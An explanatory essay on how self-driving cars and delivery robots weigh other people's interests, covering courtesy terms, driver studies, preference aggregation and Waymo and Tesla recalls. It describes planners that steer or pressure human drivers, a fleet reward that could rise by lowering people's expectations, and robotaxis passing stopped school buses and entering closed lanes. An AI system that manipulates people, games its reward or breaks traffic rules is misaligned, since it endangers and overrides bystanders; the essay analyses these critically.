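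Some probes look polite. In another simulation, the car slowed down and moved aside to find out whether the driver beside it wanted to merge. The driver took the space and finished the merge sooner, although the car's reward had no term for helping.

The more aggressive probes are harder to defend, because the drivers they are meant to identify are the ones least able to react safely. Sadigh and colleagues kept collision avoidance in the car's reward for this reason. Even so, in some experiments the car came dangerously close to the human's car or hit it, because the basic reward function balanced safety and progress badly, a problem that a better model of people doesn't fix. The researchers also didn't test whether people would put up with being probed, and they acknowledged that some might react badly.

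### A penalty for leaving the driver worse off

In the merging example, the car gains 3 and the driver loses 4. The old obstacle-avoiding planner would have waited, so a better model of the driver has left the driver worse off. The new planner uses the driver's reward function only to predict how the driver will respond, and so to work out how aggressively the car can merge.

Researchers are fairly open about steering people's behaviour. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) write that such a planner can implicitly "manipulate" the driver's actions, and they want to use this for the public good. More cars fit on the road when automated cars follow one another closely in platoons, but human drivers in between break the platoons up. An automated car could slow down in front of such a driver until the driver loses patience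 and changes lanes.

Lazar and colleagues also calculated that, on a three-lane road, putting the cars in the ideal order can add at most 20% to the capacity that a good allocation of cars to lanes already provides. Other motorists may benefit, but the driver who has to change lanes hasn't agreed to help.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, took up the objection directly. Cars that merely stayed out of people's way could afford a selfish objective, they argue, because their caution kept them polite. Once cars can predict how people will yield, the objective itself has to include consideration for others. They add a courtesy term, which in reward form gives

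score = the car's own reward − λ × max(0, the driver's cost − the driver's baseline cost).

The weight λ sets how much the driver's loss counts. With a baseline cost of 0, a merge scores 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 at λ = 0.5, so the car merges, but it scores 3 − 4 = −1 at λ = 1, so the car waits. The decision changes at λ = 0.75, where the car's gain equals the weighted loss.

The baseline is what the driver's cost would have been in an alternative situation. Sun and colleagues consider three such situations, in which the robot car is absent, does everything it can to help the driver, or carries on as it was. The three baselines are the same in a simple lane change, because the driver continues undisturbed in each case. They differ when a driver wants to turn right onto a road where the robot car is approaching from the left. The numbers below are illustrative, but the car's choices match the simulation.

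| Imagined alternative | Driver's baseline cost | Penalty if the car goes first | Car's score at λ = 1 | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | 0 | 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | yields |
| The car helps as much as it can | 0 | 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | yields |
| The car carries on as before | 4 | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | goes first |

The baseline matters because the penalty stops at zero. If the penalty could go below zero, subtracting a fixed baseline would shift every plan's penalty by the same amount and leave the ranking of plans unchanged. Once the driver is no worse off than in the imagined alternative, helping the driver more doesn't lower the car's penalty. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

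Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding what drivers owe each other. The "carries on as before" baseline seems fair when the robot car has priority, but otherwise it favours whoever is already moving. The planner recomputes the baseline at every step, so once the robot car has started to push in, the baseline might even include that pushing.

In simulated merges, a higher courtesy weight made the car leave a larger gap in front of the driver. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind the driver instead. It also waited in the middle of an intersection before turning left, while the selfish car turned at once and forced the oncoming driver to brake.

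The strangest result came from a simulation of a narrow road where the robot car had to enter the oncoming lane to get past an obstruction. With a high enough courtesy weight, it backed up to block a third car behind it so that the oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. The third car had no human driver, and Sun and colleagues admit that the manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads. Still, it shows that a car designed to be courteous to only one road user can obstruct others.

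Human drivers also seem to have something like a courtesy term. Sun and colleagues took 153 recorded lane changes from a Californian motorway and fitted two cost functions to 100 of them, one with the courtesy term and one without. On the other 53, the function with the term came much closer to the paths people drove. Testing on separate lane changes matters because an extra term nearly always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. The result doesn't settle how courteous a car should be. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might want a car to be more courteous than people are, particularly when it is empty, and say that the right weight remains hard to set.

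They also didn't ask any drivers what it was like to share a road with the courteous car. And the term penalizes only the driver's loss, so the car is still free to steer a driver's behaviour when it estimates that the driver won't be worse off. Whether that is acceptable probably depends on the case. Few people would object, for example, to a car that backs up to signal that they can go first.

### What it is like to meet one

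Scarì and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly evaluated these controllers by asking whether the car succeeds, often with simulated people. When real people took part, they usually had only brief contact with the system. One of the most thorough earlier studies had 24 participants, but each interacted with the controller in only three trials.

Their own framework is for judging a controller in four areas. Interaction effect is how the encounter leaves the human driver feeling, including trust and perceived safety. Interaction perception is whether the car's behaviour seems understandable and socially appropriate. Interaction effort is the attention and work the encounter demands. Interaction ability, the familiar criterion, is whether the car completes the manoeuvre safely and efficiently.

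To try it out, the researchers put 20 people in a virtual-reality simulator in pairs, with one car on a motorway and the other joining from a ramp. The participants believed they were always driving with each other, but in half of the trials the other car was running a version of Sadigh's controller, adapted to the simulator and retuned.

By the usual measures, the controller did reasonably well. The merging order differed only slightly from that between two humans. Collisions occurred in about 3% of trials with the controller and 1% with another person, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But with only 14 collisions in total, the experiment had little power to detect a real difference, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally safe.

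The drivers' experience differed more clearly. Participants looked at the other car for significantly longer when the controller was driving it, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher workload. They also felt safe less often after those encounters. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. Many described the controller's cars as unpredictable, aggressive or reckless, and one wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

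Scarì and colleagues acknowledge most of the experiment's weaknesses. The simulator had no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to see the other car, and the headsets were tiring. Asking about colours may have encouraged people to remember differences. The retuning is another weakness, because a poor choice of weights could make a sound method drive badly. Still, a study that counted only merges and crashes would have missed most of what the participants complained about. Scarì and colleagues suggest that safety assessments should also cover the strain on other drivers, which current rules on collisions and traffic law leave out.

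### When the driver does not fit the model

A best-response model assumes that the driver will treat the car's plan as settled and adapt to it. Fisac and colleagues argue that this reverses the obstacle view, in which the car did all the accommodating, by leaving all of it to the human. The model also assumes that the driver can see or guess exactly what the car is about to do, which is hardly realistic beyond a very short time. A real driver might speed up to close the gap, and Fisac and colleagues warn that a planner that rules this out can become undesirably aggressive.

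An alternative is to plan in two layers. The upper layer plays out a simplified game over the next five seconds, in which the human driver and the autonomous car can each react to the other every half-second. The game treats the driver as only noisily rational, so the car can't count on a perfect response. The lower layer plans the next half-second in realistic detail and uses the game's result to judge whether the car is heading for a good position.

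In a simulation of overtaking, the robot car first drove up behind a slower driver to press them to move over. If the driver stayed put, the car changed lanes and passed. Fisac and colleagues argue that a better game model needn't make a car pushier, since that depends on its objective, which could penalise making others manoeuvre abruptly. Their test car had a target speed slightly above the human's and a preference for being in front, so the pressure isn't surprising. The method handles only two vehicles at a time because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

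Engineers can look for dangerous errors in a learned driver model before using it. One technique lets a simulated driver depart from the model by a limited amount and searches for any sequence of actions that would lead to a crash. It offers little protection against a driver who departs from the model by more than this limit, and setting the limit requires data on how much real people vary.

The courtesy term has the same problems, because the car can only avoid imposing burdens that its model includes. If the model was fitted to confident drivers, the car may treat sharp braking as a minor nuisance when the person in the other car is terrified.

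### People who learn about the robot

Drivers also build models of robot cars. In the merging example, the robot car goes first because the driver would rather brake than crash. But a driver who knows that the car will always avoid a collision can speed up and make it wait. This leaves the driver 4 better off and the car 3 worse off, and anyone who has seen it work once can do it again. A car with a high courtesy weight is even easier to exploit, since it would have given way anyway.

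To discourage people from cutting in, the car would sometimes have to hold its course when they did, but its safety checks are designed to prevent that. The car could also learn that people rarely yield to it and become even more cautious, which would make cutting in more rewarding.

The evidence that people do this is indirect. Scarì and colleagues cite several field and simulator studies in which drivers followed automated vehicles more closely, accepted shorter gaps or felt more comfortable around them, often because they expected the vehicles to be predictable. This falls short of deliberate exploitation, but it suggests that people take advantage of a car they trust to react.

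In their own experiment, where the car's behaviour was hard to interpret, 13 participants noticed a difference. Five of them said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to merge in front, seven became more careful, and one reported only a slight change. These changes occurred within a single session of 40 trials. Regular commuters would have months to learn what they can get away with, and a game with a five-second horizon does not account for reputation.

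### Robots that change what people want

Most of these planners also assume that what a driver wants stays fixed during an encounter. Sadigh and colleagues mention in their work on probing that this may be false, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive because a car has probed her. They didn't test this. If it does happen, the car's estimate of her driving style could be accurate when the probe ends but not match how she drove before it.

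Slower changes would be harder to notice. Suppose drivers who meet pushy cars every day get used to braking, so a loss that once counted as 4 now counts as 2. At a courtesy weight of 1, merging now scores 3 − 2 = 1, and a car that used to wait will merge. The same courtesy term now protects drivers less because they have stopped expecting better. An engineer who refitted the driver model to recent traffic would see only an improvement in accuracy.

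Planners like these don't look far enough ahead to change drivers' habits on purpose. Sun and colleagues' car plans one second ahead and Fisac and colleagues' car five, so any such change would be a side effect. But if a system learned from a whole fleet over many months, and its reward depended on how seldom people objected to its driving, it could improve its score by driving better or by lowering people's expectations. The reward alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

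Designers could measure the driver's loss by the preferences people had before the robots arrived. That would remove the incentive, but it would also overrule drivers who have grown used to the cars and are now less bothered by braking.

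## Passengers, bystanders and the public want different things

A car that predicts other drivers well still needs an objective, and someone has to decide whose wishes it should reflect. The easiest case should be a single passenger on a quiet road. A designer could record how that person drives, infer a reward function from the recording, and have the car drive the same way.

### Being driven is different from driving

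*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, a 2017 study by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues, tested the assumption behind this plan. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) describes the study in detail. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator, with tasks such as merging onto an expressway, getting around a slow car and turning at traffic lights. In a second session they rode as passengers through four parts of the course, each driven in four styles. One was their own recorded driving and another was a different participant's. The researchers had recorded the other two, one aggressive and one defensive.

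The researchers did not tell participants that the driving they experienced as passengers might be their own. They changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed out wobbles caused by the simulator's sensitive steering. They then scored each style's defensiveness by averaging features such as the distance to the car in front, the speed in turns and how early the driver braked for a junction.

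Overall, the participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. Yet on each task, between 80% and 93% of all participants gave top marks to the style they believed was closest to theirs. The defensiveness of their preferred style correlated strongly with that of the style they believed was their own (0.86), but the latter correlated only weakly with how defensively they had actually driven (0.40). One participant complained that a car left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably", although the car was replaying that participant's own driving.

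Basu suggests the difference comes from not being in control, since earlier research found that people prefer lower speeds when somebody else is driving.

The evidence that people prefer defensive driving is weak. The preference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the others, the average preferred style was more aggressive than the participants' own, because several of them already drove more defensively than any other style on offer. The overall test also treats about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent. The evidence that people misjudge their own style looks stronger. On each task, between 46% and 67% failed to pick out their own driving, while random guessing among four styles would fail about 75% of the time. The disguise must have made this harder, but it didn't change the gaps between cars, which are a large part of what makes a style defensive.

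This is a problem for a car that copies its user. Inverse reinforcement learning, applied to someone's driving, would at best recover what they want as a driver. Asking people what they want doesn't help much either, because most of these participants would presumably have asked for a car that drives like them and then been less happy with it. A designer would do better to let people ride in several styles and rate them. Even then, a single setting from cautious to bold may be too crude, because the gap between participants' preferred style and their own varied significantly from task to task. In a later study in the same thesis, preferences differed widely on how closely the car should keep to the lane centre and how far it should stay from the road's edge, but were very similar on speed and avoiding collisions.

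### Letting the driver choose

The manual page for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a system that steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road, describes five speed profiles that customers can choose from. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, and Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often. Mad Max drives faster still and changes lanes even more often. The car also takes into account posted limits, the speed of nearby vehicles and data from other Teslas.

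A menu removes the need to guess what the driver wants, but only the driver can use it. Choosing Hurry has much the same effect as raising the weight on time saved in the merging example, and the people who have to brake have no say in that choice. A courtesy term would protect them only if someone other than the driver set its weight.

An earlier menu led to a recall because, from October 2020, it let some Teslas with a test version of the software roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to enable the function in the profile settings, every road into the junction needed a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility had to be good enough, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that drivers had to opt in to a mode called "Assertive",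 and that the function appeared to break state laws. According to InsideEVs, the middle setting, "Average", also allowed it.

Tesla met the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), twice in January 2022. It then recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update. The company knew of no collisions or injuries.

Tesla's engineers had clearly thought about bystanders, since two of the conditions concern them directly, but those conditions protect only people the car detects. A full stop gives the car and its driver another moment to notice a cyclist they have missed, and lets a pedestrian see that it is safe to step out. Drivers who enabled rolling stops saved a second or two at each junction, while much of the added risk fell on people who had not agreed to it.

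The argument has since moved to speed. In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla about its "Mad Max" driver-assistance mode after drivers wrote on social media that it could exceed posted limits. The agency added that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible" for driving the vehicle (Reuters, *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, 2025). European officials have been less willing to leave speed to the driver. Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla let the system exceed speed limits, and objected (newmobility.news, *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads*, 2026). A Belgian road-safety group then tested the system around Brussels and found that it sped in most of the 30 km/h zones they tried and attempted to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, 2026).

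On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and counts four reports, three of which are social media posts included in the petition, and no crashes, injuries or deaths. NHTSA has not endorsed the allegation or begun a defect investigation. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the agency has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, which puts the deadline at about 21 January 2027. NHTSA had announced no decision by early December 2026.

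NHTSA's summary doesn't link the allegation to the speed profiles. But if the allegation were true, the agency couldn't repeat the answer it gave about Mad Max, because a Robotaxi has no human behind the wheel and the company operating it would have chosen its speed.

Speeding in such a zone saves the passenger little time and puts bystanders at greater risk. Suppose the limit is 20 mph over 500 metres and a car drives at 30. The passenger arrives 19 seconds earlier. A child at the kerb gains nothing, and the car needs 2.25 times as far to stop once the brakes are on, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

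Some Tesla owners want to set a maximum speed themselves. In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called such a control "an anti pattern" and wrote that the company was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences", as Teslarati reported. Basu's results suggest that this will be difficult if Tesla learns from how owners drive manually. Corrections owners make while the car is driving should be more informative, because they are then reacting as passengers. Neither kind of evidence would show what people outside the car want.

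### A robot on the kerb ramp

Car designers are familiar with pedestrians and cyclists, but designers can miss some bystanders' needs altogether. In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, published by CityLab in 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described one such case. She was crossing a busy road when a Starship Technologies delivery robot stopped on the ramp she needed to get back onto the pavement. The traffic light changed while she was still in the road. The university paused its trial of the robots.

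A delivery robot waiting at the top of a kerb ramp can block a wheelchair user without hitting anyone. An objective that covers only delivery time and collisions doesn't penalize waiting there. Most passers-by would hardly notice the robot, because they can step up the kerb a metre to one side, and asking customers what they want from a delivery robot wouldn't reveal the problem either. The objective should include whether the robot leaves a path to the ramp wide enough for a wheelchair, but a designer is unlikely to add this without talking to someone who needs the ramp.

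### Averages and the worst-off

Once designers know who is affected, they still have to combine those people's wishes into one decision. Suppose a delivery robot can wait for the traffic lights on the ramp, beside it or further back, and three people rate each place from 0 to 10. The customer wants dinner soon. A pedestrian prefers the robot to wait on the ramp or beside it, because it would narrow the pavement further back. A wheelchair user needs to use the ramp, and would also have to steer around the robot if it waited further back.

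| The robot waits | Customer | Person on foot | Wheelchair user | Average | Lowest | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the ramp | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7.0 | 2 | 5.6 |
| close beside the ramp | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6.3 | 4 | 6.1 |
| back from the corner | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 | 5.3 |

The ramp has the highest average score. If only the worst-off person's score counts, the robot should move back from the corner. The geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare, is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. One very low score reduces it sharply, and here it is highest for the compromise beside the ramp.

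Each rule has a weakness that shows up when the numbers change. Averaging treats a point as if it meant the same to everyone. Being stranded in traffic is surely worse than a late dinner, so perhaps the wheelchair user's scores should count three times as much. With her scores tripled to 6, 12 and 18, averaging places the robot back from the corner instead of on the ramp. But enough people with a mild convenience at stake can still outweigh any one person, and if ten people are on foot instead of one, averaging puts the robot back on the ramp.

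The worst-off rule has the opposite fault. Moving the robot from beside the ramp to the spot further back raises the lowest score by one point but lowers the customer's by three and the person on foot's by two. The rule would still favor the move if a thousand people on foot each lost two points. It also requires scores that are comparable between people, since tripling the wheelchair user's scores would change the choice to the spot beside the ramp. And it rewards exaggeration, because whoever reports the lowest score controls the outcome.

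Tripling one person's scores doesn't change which option has the highest geometric mean, because it multiplies every row's mean by the same amount. Moving the zero point of one person's scale can change it. If the wheelchair user's scale started three points higher, giving her 5, 7 and 9, the ramp would have the highest geometric mean.

The choice among these rules matters less than which people the table includes, because all of them put the robot on the ramp if the wheelchair user's column is left out.

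### Learning rewards from many people

In practice, a robot has to learn people's preferences from a limited amount of feedback, some of it mistaken. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this: one reward model for everyone, one for each person, and a few that each serve a group of similar people.

A single model fitted to every user's labels tends to reflect the majority's preference. Suppose 20 of 30 users call a fast gait good and 10 call it bad. The model learns that the gait is good with probability 2/3, which corresponds to a positive reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. A robot trained on that reward walks fast for all 30 users. Training a separate model for each user avoids this, but it requires plenty of feedback from every person and leaves the manufacturer with many versions of the robot to check. Kim and colleagues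 give the example of medical powered exoskeletons, which must undergo software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation under US rules.

The paper's own method, PREC, first learns a compact description of the robot's movements from everyone's recordings, ignoring the labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels and refitting each group's model to its members' labels. Users outside a group keep a small weight in its model, so that a group with two or three members doesn't produce a reward based on only a handful of noisy labels. This presumably also pulls small groups slightly towards everybody else. When the groups stop changing, the method trains one policy for each.

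Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots, with 30 users who each marked 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. They compared users' average score, the average among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean. With clean labels, PREC with three or five groups beat both the single shared models and the individual ones on all three measures and all four robots. The advantage largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

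The worst-off can be treated better and still do poorly. On the four-legged robot, across versions with two, three and five groups, the average score was 0.47 out of 1, while the worst-off 30% averaged 0.17. The three measures are used only to evaluate the finished policies. PREC is trained to explain people's labels, with no added aim of improving results for whoever is doing worst.

The users were also computer programs. Each one weighed three features, such as stability and energy use, and labeled a clip good if the total passed 0.5. Real people may care about things that no such list includes. Kim and colleagues say the next step is to test with real preferences and physical robots.

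Grouping works best where each person can have a different robot. Two exoskeleton wearers with different tastes can each get a suitable gait, but a customer and a wheelchair user at the same corner have to share one robot. A single model may therefore be unavoidable in shared spaces. In *Don't park there!* (2026), which Kim and colleagues cite as an example, Bryant and colleagues trained one shared model of socially appropriate places for a robot to park in a home. Training such a model still involves resolving disagreements by one of the rules above, whether or not its designers chose the rule deliberately.

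### Crash dilemmas

The best-known attempt to ask the public about these conflicts is the Moral Machine, an online game about their most extreme form. Players saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and chose which of two groups it should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, with about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength between regions, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

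The players had volunteered and were not a representative sample. The format may also have created some of the preferences. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in *Nature* in 2020 that players had no way to ask for equal treatment. When Bigman and Gray added that option, most people chose equal treatment regardless of characteristics such as age and sex.

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in *Science* in 2016 that the people they surveyed approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers. The same person can therefore give a designer different answers, depending on whether the question is about traffic in general or their own car.

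Awad and colleagues defend such surveys on practical grounds, since people might avoid self-driving cars if they reject the rules the cars follow. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), argues that crash dilemmas distract from ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing. These come up constantly, and every car in a fleet repeats the same design choice. He also thinks the dilemmas lead people to look for a moral answer when they need a political one, because people who disagree about morals still have to share the road.

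Himmelreich's point about ordinary driving seems right for anyone writing an objective. A planner can constantly shift small risks from one person to another, for example by moving away from a lorry and towards a cyclist, but it almost never has to choose between two certain deaths. The Moral Machine's answers don't show how to weigh those small risks against each other.

Germany has given the kind of political answer Himmelreich has in mind. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry issued 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, so it may not act on the preference for the young that Moral Machine players expressed. Cars may be programmed to reduce the number of injuries in general, but not to offset one victim against another.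 The parties who create the risk also must not sacrifice people who are not involved. This last rule favours the pedestrian over the passenger, but only in an unavoidable accident. Designers must still decide how many seconds a car may delay its passenger to give a cyclist an extra metre of space.

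## Ranking rules, courtesies and orders when they conflict

Traffic law settles some trade-offs for the designer. In Texas, a driver who meets a school bus with flashing red lights must stop, and may go on only when the lights go off, the bus moves or its driver waves the car past. This applies even if the passenger is in a hurry. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had designed its robotaxis to stop for school buses, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them stopped and then drove on too soon, because the software ranked a courtesy towards buses above the duty to wait.

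### A courtesy that overrode a stop signal

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is useful when a robotaxi is blocking a bus that needs to pull out. But a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it might be impeding the bus, or another priority vehicle, and would then drive past the flashing lights to get out of the way.

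The feature existed before the fault, which began with a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the cars sometimes classified a car that was waiting correctly as an obstruction.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
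| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such cases find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses |
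| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. It said the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but the law makes drivers wait partly because a child can step out from in front of a bus too late for anyone to brake.

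With the new software, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus that is showing its signals. The filing also mentions other improvements around school buses, but not whether Waymo corrected the predictions that had triggered the problem.

### Did the fix work?

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year in Austin, Texas. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited the same 19 in an email to Waymo a few days after the letter, before the company had decided on a recall. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) contradicts the letter, saying that the district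 reported 19 violations after the update.

The five November cases are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. Later cases are stronger evidence. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

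The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company refused and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. That is a low standard, since cameras on the district's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of that, but its cars are presumably also a small share of Austin's traffic, so the totals don't show whether its cars or human drivers do better around a school bus.

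On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency, which referred to "a majority" of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation and kept their total confidential.

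Austin's figures alone can't account for that majority. Fourteen of the district's first 19 violations came before Waymo's 5 November assurance, so at most ten of the 24 known by mid-January could have followed the fix. NHTSA must have counted later months or other cities, or left out some of the early cases. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA used the query to request answers and has not found that the fix failed.

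### Closed lanes and hand signals

The cause was less clear in Waymo's next recall over priorities. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The filing lists 13 cases. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in April 2026, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May.

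The two causes need different repairs. Correcting a car's priorities helps if it detects the cones and drives between them to get away from something else, but not if it doesn't recognise the zone. Waymo tried to address both causes in an update that reached all 3,871 affected vehicles by 29 June. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which should help even when they aren't certain.

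The problem came back in the autumn, when *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. A robotaxi then tried to overtake police who were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it there too.

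California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then something blocked the officer from view and the car was involved in a collision. Waymo had finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

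Two older recalls concern physical hazards. In one, a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to drive through, but only slow down instead of stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In the other, collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers led to the recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*).

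Waymo's overall crash record is much better than this list might suggest. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reported that, as of December 2025, the company's data showed 91% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers have, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. By November 2026, Rivers was citing a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) are examining a January 2026 case in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

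Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate and still be recalled repeatedly. A car that passes a stopped school bus appears in crash statistics only if it hits something, which Waymo's cars rarely do.

### Adding penalties and ranking them

An invented example, with numbers unrelated to Waymo's actual software, shows how a courtesy can override a stop signal. A car has stopped for a school bus and can stay or go, and each choice breaks some rules by some amount.

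| Rule | Penalty for staying | Penalty for going |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for the bus | 0 | 5 |
| Do not block priority vehicles | 3 | 0 |
| Make progress | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

A planner that adds the penalties (a weighted sum with the sign reversed) picks the smaller total and drives past the bus. A planner that ranks the bus rule first compares 0 with 5 on that rule and keeps the car where it is, without comparing the other two rules.

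The blocking penalty of 3 is a mistake, since the bus isn't trying to go anywhere. With a correct prediction it would be 0, the total penalty for staying would be 3 against 5, and even the adding planner would wait. A bad trade-off can therefore remain in the software for a long time without doing harm, until an update to another component triggers it. This fits Waymo's account, in which the courtesy feature caused trouble only after the prediction method changed.

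The designer could keep the sum and raise the bus penalty from 5 to 7. But the penalty for lack of progress presumably grows as the car waits. If it grows by 1 every ten seconds, it will exceed 7 after a little over ten more seconds, and the car will go. Raising the bus penalty further would only make the car wait longer before passing. Under a ranking, no amount of waiting justifies passing the bus, which is right while children are crossing. But if the stop arm has jammed, the car will wait until somebody intervenes. The rule therefore needs an exception, such as the one in Texas law for when the bus driver waves traffic past.

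### Rulebooks

Andrea Censi, Konstantin Slutsky and colleagues (2019) worked out this kind of ranking in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and used it on the self-driving cars of a company called nuTonomy. In their scheme a rule is a function r that takes a possible outcome x and returns a number r(x), which is 0 if the outcome respects the rule and larger the worse the violation. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

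for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ ranked above r has r′(x) < r′(y).

x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. Staying behind the school bus does worse on blocking and progress but better on the bus rule, which ranks above both. Going does worse on the bus rule and does not do better on any more important rule, so staying ranks higher however much blocking or delay it causes.

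Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. A company might let its local teams decide whether crossing a solid line is worse than waiting behind a delivery van, because drivers in different cities treat the question differently. Censi and colleagues worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing priorities. Ranking two previously unranked rules is one such change. Until those rules are ranked, the rulebook doesn't determine which outcome is better in some pairs, and the planner needs another way to choose between them.

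A strict ranking can also let a tiny difference on a higher rule outweigh a large difference on a lower one. Suppose a car must pass cyclists at a distance of at least 1 metre, and this rule ranks above progress. The car would then wait behind a cyclist for ten minutes rather than pass at 99 centimetres. If the rule were instead to pass as far away as possible, progress would hardly ever count, because two plans almost never leave exactly the same distance. Designers therefore have to decide how much distance is enough. This means trading the cyclist's safety against the passenger's time, much like choosing a weight, but designers do it only once and in units that other people can check.

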